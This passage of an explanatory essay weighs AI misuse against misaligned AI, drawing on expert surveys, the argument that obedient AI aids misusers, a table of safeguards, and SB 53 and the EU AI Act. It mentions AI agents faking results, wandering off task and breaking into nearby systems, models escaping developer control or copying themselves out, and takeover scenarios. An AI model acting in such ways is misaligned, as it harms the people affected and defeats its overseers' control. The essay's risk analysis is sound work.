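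These probabilities are high partly because the definition sets a low financial threshold. Fraud of all kinds, with or without AI, already costs an estimated $442 billion a year, more than four times that threshold, and the world withstands it. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. People who study misalignment or weapons therefore supplied most of the estimates for those risks, and they may have chosen their subject because it worried them.

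Saeri and colleagues point out that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Such a threshold avoids the need to rank risks, because every risk above it must be reduced. It can also exaggerate small differences. With pragmatic measures, weapons and cyberattacks stay above the threshold at 12% while misaligned AI drops below it at 9%, and the researchers warn that slightly different definitions could move a risk from one side to the other.

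Of all the figures in these surveys, those in the second column come closest to measuring where effort would help. When experts assumed pragmatic measures, their figures fell by nine points for weapons and cyberattacks and by eight for misaligned AI, which is practically a tie. However, the researchers left each expert to imagine the measures, and never asked which would work or what they would cost.

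The MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a category for people who use AI to commit fraud but, like most classifications, has none for grift, where people lie about the AI they are selling. If an untested hospital system killed patients, the deaths would probably count under "lack of capability or robustness".

A more recent survey gives more support to those who fear carelessness, because it suggests that the first large AI disaster could easily be one that neither a person nor an AI intended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one in four chance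 of coming by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and people deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents.

The same panel considered a far worse event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The speed of progress therefore matters more than most other points in this debate, and faster progress increases both dangers. The experts also expected rapid progress to increase the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI from $46 billion to $70 billion in 2031.

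National security professionals tend to put misuse first. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the United States. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent incidents would have influenced the results.

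Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a similar order in what worries researchers most. Malicious use was chosen by 11% and misuse by 10%, while only 3% chose the existential threat from out-of-control AI. The other 97% don't necessarily think the threat is negligible, since a researcher could believe that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

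None of these surveys of catastrophes and worries ranks the dangers by their chance of ending civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki explain how to get from one to the other:

Existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes permanent) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

The last term covers cases such as people gradually handing over control without a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that one such catastrophe in 1,000 would be permanent. The existential risk from misuse is then 0.02%. Suppose also that misaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that one in ten of those would be permanent, and that there is another 0.5% chance that people lose control gradually. The existential risk from misaligned AI is then 1%, which is 50 times the risk from misuse, even though misuse is four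 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Why the numbers differ so much

The best-known recent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in September 2026, when he publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put it at ">10% within the next decade" and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to sell fear.

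A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 5% over the first five. Hubinger did not claim that the risk is spread evenly, and it would be lower at first if it depends on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. His explanation shows that alignment worries him, but his number covers any way that AI might kill everyone.

Other well-known estimates combine the two risks. Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% includes human misuse, though it often appears in lists of people's fears about runaway AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his explanation that the range adds the chance of something going wrong with the model to the chance of something going wrong with "people, organizations, nation states". The range is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong", which need not mean extinction.

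Sources can report different estimates even for the same person. The list in the same work gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%, whereas Grey and Segerie give it as 10% to 20%. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own impression and that he lowers it because other experts disagree. Grey and Segerie attribute much of the variation in experts' estimates to missing time frames, different meanings of "doom" and different assumptions about how AI will develop.

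Who is asked matters at least as much. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% when the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject put nearly the same question to their audience. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. The choice of average matters too, because a minority of very high answers pulled the researchers' mean up to 16.2%, more than three times their median.

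The wording of a survey question can produce contradictory estimates. Grace's team asked another group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, double the figure for AI in general. A part can't be more likely than the whole, so the more specific question must have made the danger easier to imagine, though random differences between the groups may also have contributed. This is a serious problem for comparing misuse with misalignment, because a survey could make either risk look larger by describing it more vividly.

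*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, with 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, and almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from much of the same text, including a great deal of writing about loss of control, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

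These numbers show that neither side can fairly call the other's fear fringe. They can't show which danger is greater, and a gap of a few percentage points between two dangers means very little.

### Does obedient AI make misuse worse?

So far the two risks have appeared as separate quantities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that they are connected, because making AI obedient helps whoever gives the orders. They consider AGI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Their argument has four steps:

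1. If such a system is misaligned, it may take power from people in order to pursue its own goals.
2. Developers try to prevent this by aligning it, so that it tries to do what its designers or users want.
3. Some designers and users want terrible things, and an AI this capable could give them more power than anyone has ever had.
4. They could not carry out their plans with an AI that ignored them, so success at alignment makes this kind of misuse possible.

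The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin disputes the first step. He argues that extreme power may be no more useful to an AI than a moderate amount, and that the AI might do better by working on its goal directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior AI could take power with little effort while also working on its goal directly. Other critics expect training to produce a collection of habits rather than a single-minded planner. The reply is that planning is too useful for such an AI to lack it, and that seeking power could itself be one of the habits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the case for the first step credible but not proven. If it is wrong, alignment work prevents less harm than its supporters think, and any help that work gives dictators becomes harder to justify.

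The second step leaves out whether the model obeys its developer or its users. A model can obey its developer and refuse a customer, and companies already train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons. This makes the model less useful to a terrorist without making it any more likely to defy the developer. But refusals don't stop the developer, or a government that controls the developer, from misusing the model. Anyone who steals the model or downloads an open one can also often train the refusals away.

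There is some evidence of a trade-off between the two risks in current systems. Training an agent not to fake its results or wander off its task also makes it more useful to criminals. The hackers who attacked Taiwan's government needed agents that would keep working towards a goal for four days, and an honest company wants the same persistence in an agent that does its accounts.

Other evidence, however, suggests that some measures can reduce both risks. OpenAI's models broke into nearby systems far less often with the setup OpenAI uses in its products, and there is no obvious reason why that setup would help a criminal. Controls around a model can restrain both the model and its user. Experiments on emergent misalignment showed that harmful training can also create misalignment, so a developer who prevented such training would reduce both risks.

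Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the conflict is a trade-off that depends on circumstances rather than an inescapable dilemma. Researchers could measure the trade-off by comparing copies of a model from before and after a given kind of alignment training, with refusals switched off in both. They would record how often each copy disobeyed and how much it helped volunteers carry out a harmless imitation of a crime. If disobedience fell and the help stayed the same, that kind of training would not have made the model more useful to criminals.

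Whether alignment work is worth doing depends on how much it reduces the risk of an AI takeover and how much it raises the risk of misuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it cuts the risk of a takeover from 4% to 1% but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 3%. The two risks together fall from 6% to 4%, so the work is worth doing. If it raised the risk of misuse to 6% instead, the total would rise to 7%, and the developers would have done better to stop.

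### Measures that help against both

Some safeguards reduce both dangers, so people can support them without agreeing on which is greater. Others reduce one danger but increase another. It helps to divide misuse into abuse by outsiders, such as criminals and terrorists, and abuse by people who already hold power.

| Measure | Criminals and terrorists | Rulers and AI companies | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
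| Security against theft | Reduces the risk | Little effect | Reduces the risk |
| Incident reporting | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Outside audits | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Open weights | Increase it | Reduce it | Could do either |
| Strict obedience | Increases it | Increases it | Reduces it |
| Concentrated control | Reduces it | Increases it | Could do either |

Better security stops thieves from stealing a model, and many of the same barriers stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The main drawback is that strict secrecy can also keep out honest researchers.

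Incident reporting has already proved useful, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases and find them. Other potential victims can learn from reports of fraud and hacking in the same way. But companies have reasons to stay silent, so a reporting scheme needs penalties for concealment and some protection for those who come forward.

Outside auditors can check an AI system for dangerous abilities, signs of hidden aims, and loyalties someone has secretly built in. They help only if they are honest and independent, because a false audit can disable several other safeguards at once.

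Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run them. This spreads power and lets outsiders look for faults. It also means that nobody can ban a criminal from using these open-weight models, or recall one that turns out to be misaligned. Today's open-weight models probably add more to the risk of fraud than to the risk of an AI takeover, but that could change as they improve.

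Concentrated control has roughly the opposite effects. A few closely supervised companies are easier to inspect than thousands of anonymous users, and terrorists would have more trouble obtaining their models. But concentration would make a coup easier, and if the companies all relied on one model and it were misaligned, there might be no equally capable system to oppose it.

Of the six measures, only strict obedience clearly forces a trade-off between the risk of misaligned AI and the risk of every kind of misuse. With open weights and concentrated control, the sharper trade-off is between the risks from two groups of people who might misuse AI. A government that fears terrorists will want to restrict access to the best models, while citizens who fear their government will want their own copies. Both fear misuse, so deciding that it is the greater danger doesn't settle their disagreement.

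Extra money for the shared measures will eventually achieve little, and funders will then have to choose between specialised projects. This choice is easier than it looks, because the projects differ in quality and cost as well as in the danger they address. A well-run programme to detect new diseases is a better use of money than a badly designed alignment experiment, and a good alignment experiment is a better use than a report about deepfakes that nobody reads.

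### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Attention is also limited, and critics such as Bode fear that warnings about extinction use it up. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Everyone then rated how worried they were about various risks.

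Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both kinds of risk at once.

The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, but legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. To test the critics' complaint, researchers would have to track whether governments spend less on fraud or discrimination, investigate them less and pass fewer laws against them when extinction is in the news.

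### How two laws cover both

Two of the main laws on advanced AI cover both dangers. One is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with enormous computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve a model that gives expert help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, which is misuse. It might also involve a model that evades its developer's control, or that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The largest developers must publish their plans for handling such risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The law also addresses grift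 in part, by forbidding developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that helps companies comply names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

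The Act also covers more ordinary carelessness, such as a company selling hospitals untested software for sorting emergency patients. It classes such software as high-risk, and its rules for that class, which the Commission has proposed to delay, require accuracy testing and human oversight. SB 53 probably would not cover the company unless it had also trained one of the world's largest models.
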